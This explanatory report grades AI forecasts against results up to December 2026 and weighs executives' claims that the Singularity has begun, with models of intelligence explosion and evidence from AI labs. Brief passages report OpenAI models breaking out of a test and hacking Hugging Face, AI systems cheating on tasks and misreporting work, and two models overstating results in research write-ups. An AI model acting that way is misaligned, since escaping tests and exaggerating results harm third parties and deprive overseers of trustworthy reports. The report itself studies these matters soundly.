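The table lists eight forecasts in order of their predicted dates. For the surveys, the predicted date is the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

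| Forecast | Who and when | Predicted date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations a second | Kurzweil, 2005 | About 2020 | Missed. In 2025 it bought about a two-hundredth of that |
| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | AI researchers, 2016 | 2022 | Missed. Robots fold clothes in a few homes |
| AI is smarter than any single person | Musk, December 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
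| A computer passes the Turing test under the rules of the bet with Kapor | Kurzweil, 2002 | 2029 | Open. A model passed an easier version in 2025 |
| A robot installs the wiring in a new house | AI researchers, 2023 | 2040 | Open |
| AI does a machine-learning study and writes a paper fit for a leading conference | AI researchers, 2023 | 2042 | Unsettled. An AI paper passed review for a workshop in 2025 |
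| AI routinely proves publishable theorems, including ones it thought of | AI researchers, 2023 | 2045 | Partly met in 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing problem in mathematics | AI researchers, 2023 | 2050 | Met in 2026, though people guided some of the work |

### Mathematics

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks as well as HLMI, and collected around 250 estimates for each. They counted a task as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, if it chose to. Respondents gave most of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The longest forecast, 27 years, was for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize.

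In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how common prime numbers are.

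Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checking programs had accepted it.

The survey's wording was stricter than the headlines, since it required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results fit the wording better, although many of the problems were less famous. Even on the strict reading, the forecast of 2050 looks too late.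 It would be about right only if AI still needed a mathematician's guidance on famous problems for another two decades.

A 50% chance within 27 years allows for an early success. If the chance were the same every year, it would total about 7% over the first three years. The respondents' Brier score would still be very poor, at 0.86.

Other forecasters did no better. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that in a similar survey in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for such a problem. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Williams, even after Navier–Stokes, superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed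 that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

One large improvement in mathematical AI could explain all of these misses, so they are not independent, but they do show that many well-informed people made the same error. Todd thought he had overestimated the gap between hard problems with known answers, which AI was already solving, and problems that need a new idea. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a program can check a proof immediately and without a laboratory, which is possible in few other sciences.

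For this reason the proof is weaker evidence of general intelligence than its fame suggests. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But Williams points out that the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. People often choose a milestone because they assume that only a mind with broad abilities could reach it, as Koch and Tononi did with their test of describing a picture. When a narrower system reaches it first, both the forecast date and the assumption behind the milestone can be wrong.

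Respondents in 2023 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2045. To meet the forecast, AI had to do this routinely and think of the theorems as well as prove them. Its solutions to famous problems in 2026 are strong evidence that it can prove such theorems, but people had posed those problems. Choosing which theorems are worth proving is closer to what the AI Futures Project calls research taste.

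### Research papers and easier tasks

The forecast most relevant to an intelligence explosion was about AI research. Respondents expected that in 19 years, by 2042, AI would be able to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, carry out the study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. They expected AI to be able to replicate a published paper in 12 years.

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers scored one paper highly enough for acceptance, and the company then withdrew it. Workshops accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and Sakana judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. The experiment therefore did not meet the survey's test, but it took place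 17 years before the predicted date. Passing the test would also be weak evidence of recursive self-improvement, since a paper can be good enough to publish without helping anyone build better AI.

Forecasts for easier tasks have been more accurate. Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able, by 2028, to build a website that takes payments, download and fine-tune a language model, and write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's own work. Coding agents can already do the first two. The song forecast is harder to judge because the result depends on the musician and the listeners.

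ChatGPT's release changed these task forecasts surprisingly little. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents had evidently come to expect faster progress in AI generally without working out what that meant for particular problems, including the mathematical ones.

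### Robots

Researchers were too optimistic about laundry. In 2016 they expected robots to fold it better than a typical clothing-shop worker in about six years, or around 2022 (Lubin, *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*). In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks that robots were beginning to master.

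The best evidence of progress came a day later. The American company Sunday had put its robot Memo into 20 homes that autumn, without extra training for each home. 周 (2026), a Chinese technology reporter, gives the company's results in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. Memo folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions with no hardware failures, and worked without a remote operator for 99.8% of the time. This is impressive, but the survey's test was whether a robot could fold as well and as fast as a shop worker. The figures don't cover speed or neatness, so the forecast is at least four years late.

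Robots have done better at running than at handling laundry. Fung (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, beating Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The survey had asked about a different race, 5 kilometres through city streets against the fastest human runners. Few people would have guessed that a robot would outrun Bolt before one could reliably put away laundry. Laundry is hard for robots because cloth changes shape whenever they touch it, and because developers have far less data on how hands move than on how people write.

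In 2016, researchers predicted that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds within three years, but it had not done so by early 2023.

At first, the researchers' forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) counted nine milestones that they had expected by March 2023 and judged that ten had happened. He gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Multiplying every forecast time by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

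Over six or seven years, the 2016 researchers' forecasts were on average neither too early nor too late. Their score of 0.21, however, was only a little better than they would have got by always answering 50%. They predicted quite well how many tasks AI would master, but were much worse at predicting which ones.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task, so early success in mathematics cannot bring it forward if robots still do housework poorly. The forecast in the 2023 survey was that machines would be able to wire a new house in 17 years, and the mathematics results of 2026 are no reason to expect this sooner.

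### The bet and the hardware curve

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor has three years left. In August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, still listed the forecast behind the bet as pending. Machines have passed easier versions of the Turing test. In the best-known experiment, which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published in 2025, 284 people took part in five-minute conversations. Each judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was human.

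In a Turing test, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time when researchers had instructed it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, judges picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Turing had predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 exceeded that figure about 25 years later than he had predicted.

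The bet is a much harder test because its judges spend two hours with each participant, at least 24 times as long as a San Diego conversation. A computer that matched GPT-4.5's performance under those conditions, ranking above any given person 73% of the time, would probably win the bet for Kurzweil, but it is unclear whether one could. Most people make small talk in a five-minute conversation, while a determined judge with two hours can return to earlier answers, look for contradictions and ask about the experience of having a body, which is where Kapor expected machines to fail.

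The test also measures acting, because the computer has to adopt a persona. A computer could be better than people at many kinds of work and still lose because it answers too quickly or knows too much. It could also win without being able to do most jobs. Kurzweil treated passing the Turing test as equivalent to human-level intelligence, but one of his two claims about 2029 may well come true without the other.

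His hardware forecast has failed. He predicted that by about 2020, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second, which he equated with one human brain. The forecast relied partly on specialised chips, and the relevant ones for AI are graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 for $2,000, does about 10^14 calculations a second at standard 32-bit precision. That is 5 × 10^13 for $1,000, or one two-hundredth of what he predicted.

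The same card falls short of 10^16 operations a second for $1,000 even if we count calculations with less precise numbers, which often work well for AI. Nvidia advertises more than 3 × 10^15 operations a second for it, using 4-bit numbers and assuming that half of the values in the network are zero. That is only a sixth of 10^16 per $1,000, and a 4-bit operation does much less work than the calculations on Kurzweil's original chart.

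From 5 × 10^13 it takes 7.6 more doublings to reach 10^16. The date depends on how long each one takes:

- At 16 months, the rate implied by Kurzweil's 2024 book, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in about 2035.
- At two and a half years, the rate that Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu measured in 2022 from 470 graphics processors, it happens in about 2044.

Kurzweil's method, applied to measured computing prices and the decade he allowed for software, gives 2045 at the earliest for computers that match people. If computers match people by 2029, his predicted date will have been right, but not for the reasons he gave.

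### Two forecasting contests

Forecasts for a single year are easier to learn from because the results arrive while people still remember the reasoning. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people about how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the answers. Most entrants with experience in AI had five years or less. Half of all entrants expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in the large surveys expected it.

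Entrants predicted the best AI scores on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The starting scores on two of them jumped while entries were still open, after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
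| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The entrants slightly overestimated scores on software faults and underestimated those on computer use and, most of all, cybersecurity. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores because these might attract scrutiny.

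The entrants were worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The organisers contributed to the error by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date and should have been about $6.4 billion. But many entrants also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, and it grew nearly fivefold.

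The entrants also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who spend their time thinking about AI probably overestimate how much others think about it.

Entrants who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. This makes it hard to settle the argument about the Singularity by seeing who best predicts next year's benchmarks. People can agree about how fast scores will rise and still disagree completely about what a machine with those scores can do in the world.

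The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members were less excited about AI, made benchmark forecasts that were much too low. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

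The jump was smaller than it looks. A reader of the report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven points. Before GPT-5.2, four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%, but with so few problems, that score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 12%. The forecast still failed because the question was about the highest score, but the result is not good evidence of five years of progress in a month.

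In April and May 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, using METR's measure with a required success rate of 80%. When the survey began, the best model could manage tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The best result was already close to the year-end forecasts before some members of the panel had answered.

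For eight-hour tasks, the median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The Mythos result was less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. The experts' date therefore implies that each doubling would take more than two years, though the previous one had taken months.

### Todd's review and the company leaders

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

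Todd included his own forecasts, which had been more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the revenue forecast in *AI 2027* was too low. In its scenario, the largest AI company earns revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

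Todd offers a plausible reason for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. His approach was still a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, and it would have looked better if progress had slowed.

The verdict depends heavily on which forecasts Todd chose. Most were about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI did exceptionally well over those 18 months. Had he reviewed forecasts about laundry, household repairs and public opinion, he would have found that forecasters expected too much. Todd notes that he and most others correctly predicted little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. Hanson's version of explosive growth would appear in those figures. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for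 the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

Benchmark results are also only weakly independent as evidence, because a better model usually scores higher on all of them. A forecaster who underestimates one model can therefore be wrong on five tests through a single mistake. The AI Digest's entrants were close on most benchmarks, so "almost everyone" is too broad. A fairer conclusion is that most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks that a computer can set and mark.

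Todd suggests that anyone who read company leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. The upper end of that range is only a year later than the leaders' figure, but it is three times as long. If the same correction applies to longer forecasts, Altman's statement in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive within four years is compatible with any date up to 2037. Nobody knows whether errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, because the leaders' longer forecasts have not come due.

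Several short-range forecasts by leaders of AI companies had reached their target dates by December 2026. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. People still wrote most of the world's software that September, although Amodei said in October that the figure was true of many teams at Anthropic. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

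AI Forecast Ledger marks all three forecasts as missed. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions and counted only one as a success, the reverse of Todd's picture. However, it grades the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the more extreme ones. Its grading is also rough, since it treats Altman's statement as a forecast even though he said only that agents "may" join the workforce. The one success was Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky had given this a probability of at least 16%, but he got credit because Paul Christiano, the AI researcher on the other side of the bet, had given it 8%.

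In the oldest miss on the list, Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals were short of them, so his career advice was plainly bad. But a count of radiologists does not show whether a machine can read a scan as well as they can. Even if it can, a hospital may need more radiologists because they also do work besides reading scans.

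## Claims in 2026 that the Singularity has begun, and the evidence of acceleration

As earlier forecasts came due, several technology executives went from predicting the Singularity to saying that it had begun or was about to begin. Most meant something less extreme than Vinge, Good or Kurzweil had described. By December 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, but nobody had shown that the research had begun to speed itself up, and economic growth looked ordinary.

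### What the speakers meant

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Claim | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk, xAI | "We have entered the singularity" | Post on X |
| 19 May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | We are at its "foothills" | Google's developer conference |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | We are now "in the singularity" | Podcast |
| 19 August | Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | It began on 1 January | Letter to investors |
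| 17 October | Jack Clark, Anthropic | We are in its early stages | Lecture to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
| 6 December | Sam Altman, OpenAI | We are "on the eve" of it | Podcast |

Musk did not define the Singularity. He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that he did more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Musk's reply, which Kahn (2026) quotes in *Welcome to the singularity*, came just after the deadline for his own forecast of an AI smarter than any single person. Holz's experience is evidence that AI had become good at coding, but not of much else.

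Hassabis made a weaker claim. He ended more than two hours of product announcements with the line about foothills, after debating with colleagues whether to include it. Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, reports his explanation that the word "means the era that we're in". His evidence was that AI agents and coding tools had started to work properly and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. At an event described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in June, he said that people would recognise the foothills only ten years later. The metaphor implies that the Singularity itself is still ahead, and Hassabis did not think AGI existed yet. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he expected it could arrive in four years or sooner, the early end of the range he had given the previous August.

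Altman's statements are hard to reconcile. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon. In July 2026 he said it was inside the Singularity, but in December he said it was on the eve of the Singularity. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took the July remark to mean that AI could now improve itself and set off rapid progress. But Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that in December Altman described full recursive self-improvement as a button that people had yet to push. He was not very confident that pushing it would go well, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far the self-improvement could go.

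Altman also said in December that it is hard to have good intuitions about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He wanted governments to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, so that people could still understand the future and predict it well. Losing that ability is what Vinge meant by the Singularity, so Altman was asking governments to prevent it.

Stripe, a company that processes payments for online businesses, used the mildest definition. In their letter, the Collison brothers and a third executive called the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" and set aside its apocalyptic associations. They wrote that Stripe had "simply seen" a large inflection in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies (Stripe, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the letter, and Payments Dive reported that a Stripe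 spokesperson had confirmed it was authentic. Stripe's definition does not require superhuman machines or a feedback loop. It is closest to Hanson's, a sudden departure from an old growth rate, though Hanson meant a jump of sixtyfold or more.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the clearest definition. Kahn reports that he quoted Vinge as defining the Singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people will struggle to keep up with. Clark (2026) published the lecture in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, and commented that AI was beginning to work at the frontier of human science, "sometimes autonomously". In a later issue, he again defined the singularity by the rate of scientific and technological progress. This definition leaves out the event that Vinge put first, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, but people can check it one field at a time.

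Clark's claim is arguably reasonable for mathematics. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn writes that mathematicians may need months or even years to work through them. Nobody has produced a comparable backlog in medicine or engineering, where a result has to survive trials or tests on real equipment. Mathematics is an unusual field, and Clark's claim is still a forecast for the others.

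### Interests and objections

Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Clark all had a commercial reason to talk about the Singularity, because they work for companies that sell AI. When Clark spoke, Anthropic was preparing to go public in November. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) mentions reports that the expected valuation had fallen from about $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. Altman called the Singularity "hugely positive" in a July podcast that came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

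Stripe does not build AI models, but it earns fees from companies that do. In its letter, it reported that 88% of the companies on the *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI companies were its customers. It also announced its largest acquisition, OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. Stripe argued that staying private was a growing advantage because the world was becoming harder to predict. That conclusion suited its managers, whose investors might prefer a stock-market listing.

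These interests are a reason to discount the declarations, but they don't make the declarations false. Executives at AI companies also see systems that outsiders don't, and both Altman and Clark called for restrictions that would bind their own companies. A sceptic can reply that warning about a product's power also advertises it. Only measurements can resolve this disagreement.

A reply published the same week, *the silicon god delusion*, objected to "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty" in Stripe's letter. The objection is half fair. Stripe treated it as clear that the global economy would grow a great deal, and it dated the start of the Singularity to 1 January without any measurement precise to the day. But it also warned that nobody could know in detail how AI would reshape the world, and that many predictions by wise people had already failed.

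The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a more substantial objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work around them. On this view, AI could be as important as electricity and still spread at a speed people can follow. The argument is strong for hospitals and government offices but weaker for AI laboratories, whose staff can start using a new model the day they finish it. An intelligence explosion would therefore most likely begin there.

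### The returns to research effort

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in September, makes the most careful recent case that such an explosion could happen. It defines the event as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors, from universities, research institutes and companies, include Geoffrey Hinton, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They also include Eric Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, who served on the 2009 AAAI panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

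The mechanism is Good's, with software as the thing that improves. Better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, because more copies run on the same computers or each copy does better work. That workforce then produces better AI. Chan and colleagues estimate how large the workforce could be once AI reaches expert level, assuming that it costs about as much to run as today's systems:

1. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
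2. In a test of AI research skills, models used about 5 × 10^5 tokens on work that would take a person a day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. But a large workforce is not enough for an explosion, because good ideas get harder to find, an objection Hanson raised in 1998. The returns to research effort, or r, measure how much progress extra research produces despite this. If research effort doubles and stays doubled, the quality of AI software ends up about r doublings higher than it would have been.

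If AI does all the research, one doubling of software quality doubles the research workforce, which leads to r further doublings of quality. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, as in the nuclear chain reaction that Yudkowsky described. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

In the underlying model, software quality A grows at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the research workforce, λ measures how much more a larger workforce gets done, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is r.

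Researchers have estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying parameters, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the workforce's output by 2^1.40, or 2.64, while the next doubling takes 2^1.01, or 2.01, times as much work. Progress becomes 1.31 times as fast (2.64/2.01), so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

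The projection starts from the recent pace of software improvement, which has halved the computing power needed for training every 4.5 months. Each doubling of efficiency would come faster than the last, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times faster than today, and a year's progress at the current pace would take about five weeks.

The range of 1.2 to 1.9 allows quite different futures. The table uses the same starting point and sets β at 1, so λ equals r.

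| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | Halves in about 19 months |
| 1 | The same | Stays constant |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | Ten times faster in about 31 months |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | Ten times faster in about 17 months |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | Ten times faster in about 9 months |

The data do not rule out the first row. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range of plausible values for r extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the gains that researchers credited to better ideas may have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower in a loop that ran on software alone. However, the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

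The schedule could be wrong even if the value of r is right. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Keeping the average r and setting λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty in r.

### Four frictions and a limit

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else gets in the way. Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions, and r measures only one of them:

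- **Diminishing returns.** This is the friction that r measures, and the estimates suggest, on limited data, that AI could overcome it.
- **Computing power and data.** Researchers have to test ideas on computers. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the available evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they must. The supply of text from the internet will also grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace, although AI can generate its own practice material in fields such as coding, where a program can check the answers.
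- **Tasks that resist automation.** In theory, fast enough automation elsewhere can make up for them. There is no good evidence about which tasks these will be.
- **Slow processes.** A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it, but it is unclear how far that can go.

The time needed for a full training run soon conflicts with this schedule. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, the third takes less than three months and the ninth about two weeks. The loop could keep that pace only if most improvements didn't require a full training run, or if each run produced several doublings.

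Models like the one above can reach infinity on a definite date. With the average figures, the ever-shorter doublings add up to about 19 months, so the model reaches infinity only two months after progress has become ten times faster. Chan and colleagues accept that this can't really happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found that even the models usually don't reach infinity once they include the time AI needs to build its successor, which he calls the generation time.

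A hyperbolic quantity that starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to its square reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it can change only at the end of each unit, when the square of its current value is added, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows faster than any exponential but is still finite after any finite number of steps.

To reach infinity by some date, the loop must repeat infinitely many times before then, so the generation time must shrink quickly towards zero. Halving it every round would be enough, as in the series that Yudkowsky described in 1996. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on would shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit. The amount AI improves in each round matters far less, since even a constant gain would be enough if the rounds shrank fast enough, and no gain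 would be enough if they didn't.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero, so an intelligence explosion would probably not be a singularity in the mathematical sense. People worried about the consequences would still have reason for concern, because even with a generation time of three months, the quantity in the example grows three-million-fold in 15 months.

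His result also suggests measuring how long an improvement made by AI takes to become part of the AI that does the next piece of research. Shorter doubling times are a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but they could come from bigger jumps between models rather than from a shorter loop.

### Reports from inside the laboratories

Chan and colleagues write that the gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although newer systems were probably approaching it. Clark put his name to the paper a few weeks before he told the IMF that the Singularity had begun. The two statements are compatible only because he defined the Singularity as faster science, while the paper was about AI that speeds up its own development.

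AI's share of the work has grown quickly. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that it completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper also reports that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

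Google DeepMind measured AI's effect on the company's own progress and found no significant speed-up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by the news site Decrypt in October 2026, reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI abilities kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

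These findings are consistent with each other. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI does all of it instantly, the research can at most double in speed. If the researcher then has to check the code or wait for an available computer to run it, most of that gain disappears. A laboratory can therefore automate nearly all of its coding without progressing much faster.

The following month, The News International reported in *DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His claim and the October report could both be true, because harder problems could absorb the gain, as with the chip engineers in Hanson's 1998 objection. AI could then be essential to the latest model without making progress any faster than before. The October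 finding still deserves more weight, since it rests on a measured trend rather than an executive's judgement in an interview.

The best evidence of acceleration is METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In Chan and colleagues' model, full automation would double the pace after two or three doublings of software quality, so this could be an early stage of a self-reinforcing loop. It could also be a single gain from better tools or more computers. Later progress will distinguish the two, because it will keep speeding up only if there is a loop.

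Epoch AI tested an ability closer to what the loop requires, inventing better ways to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it gave two models a problem for which people had recently devised a new training method. The models had not seen the method, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weaker evidence that AI can invent one.

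This was a demanding test, because people publish the methods that work, and good researchers make many failed attempts for each one. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have found only a small part of the improvement, so the result doesn't show that AI is worse than most of the people it would replace. But the models could not reliably produce the successes that the best researchers occasionally have, and much of the progress in AI may depend on those successes. The exaggerated write-ups are also a problem for automated research, because each round builds on the reported results of the last.

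### Tests for an economic singularity

Stripe's claim, and part of Clark's, is about the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics at Yale, worked out what an approaching singularity would look like in economic data. He used the term for a point at which growth accelerates sharply, and his benchmark was growth of 20% a year, which doubles the economy in under four years.

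In his analysis, growth depends on how easily computing can replace other things. Suppose people spend half their money on computing and half on everything else, and the price of computing halves. If they then buy three times as much computing, its share of their spending rises to 60%, and its rapid progress counts for more in the overall economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, its share falls to 43%. The economy then depends increasingly on things that improve slowly, such as housing or nursing, and growth stays modest however good computers get.

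The same reasoning applies to production. If firms can easily replace workers with machines and software, they will keep adding more as these get cheaper, owners of capital will receive a growing share of income, and economic growth will speed up. If some human work remains essential, it will limit how fast the economy can grow.

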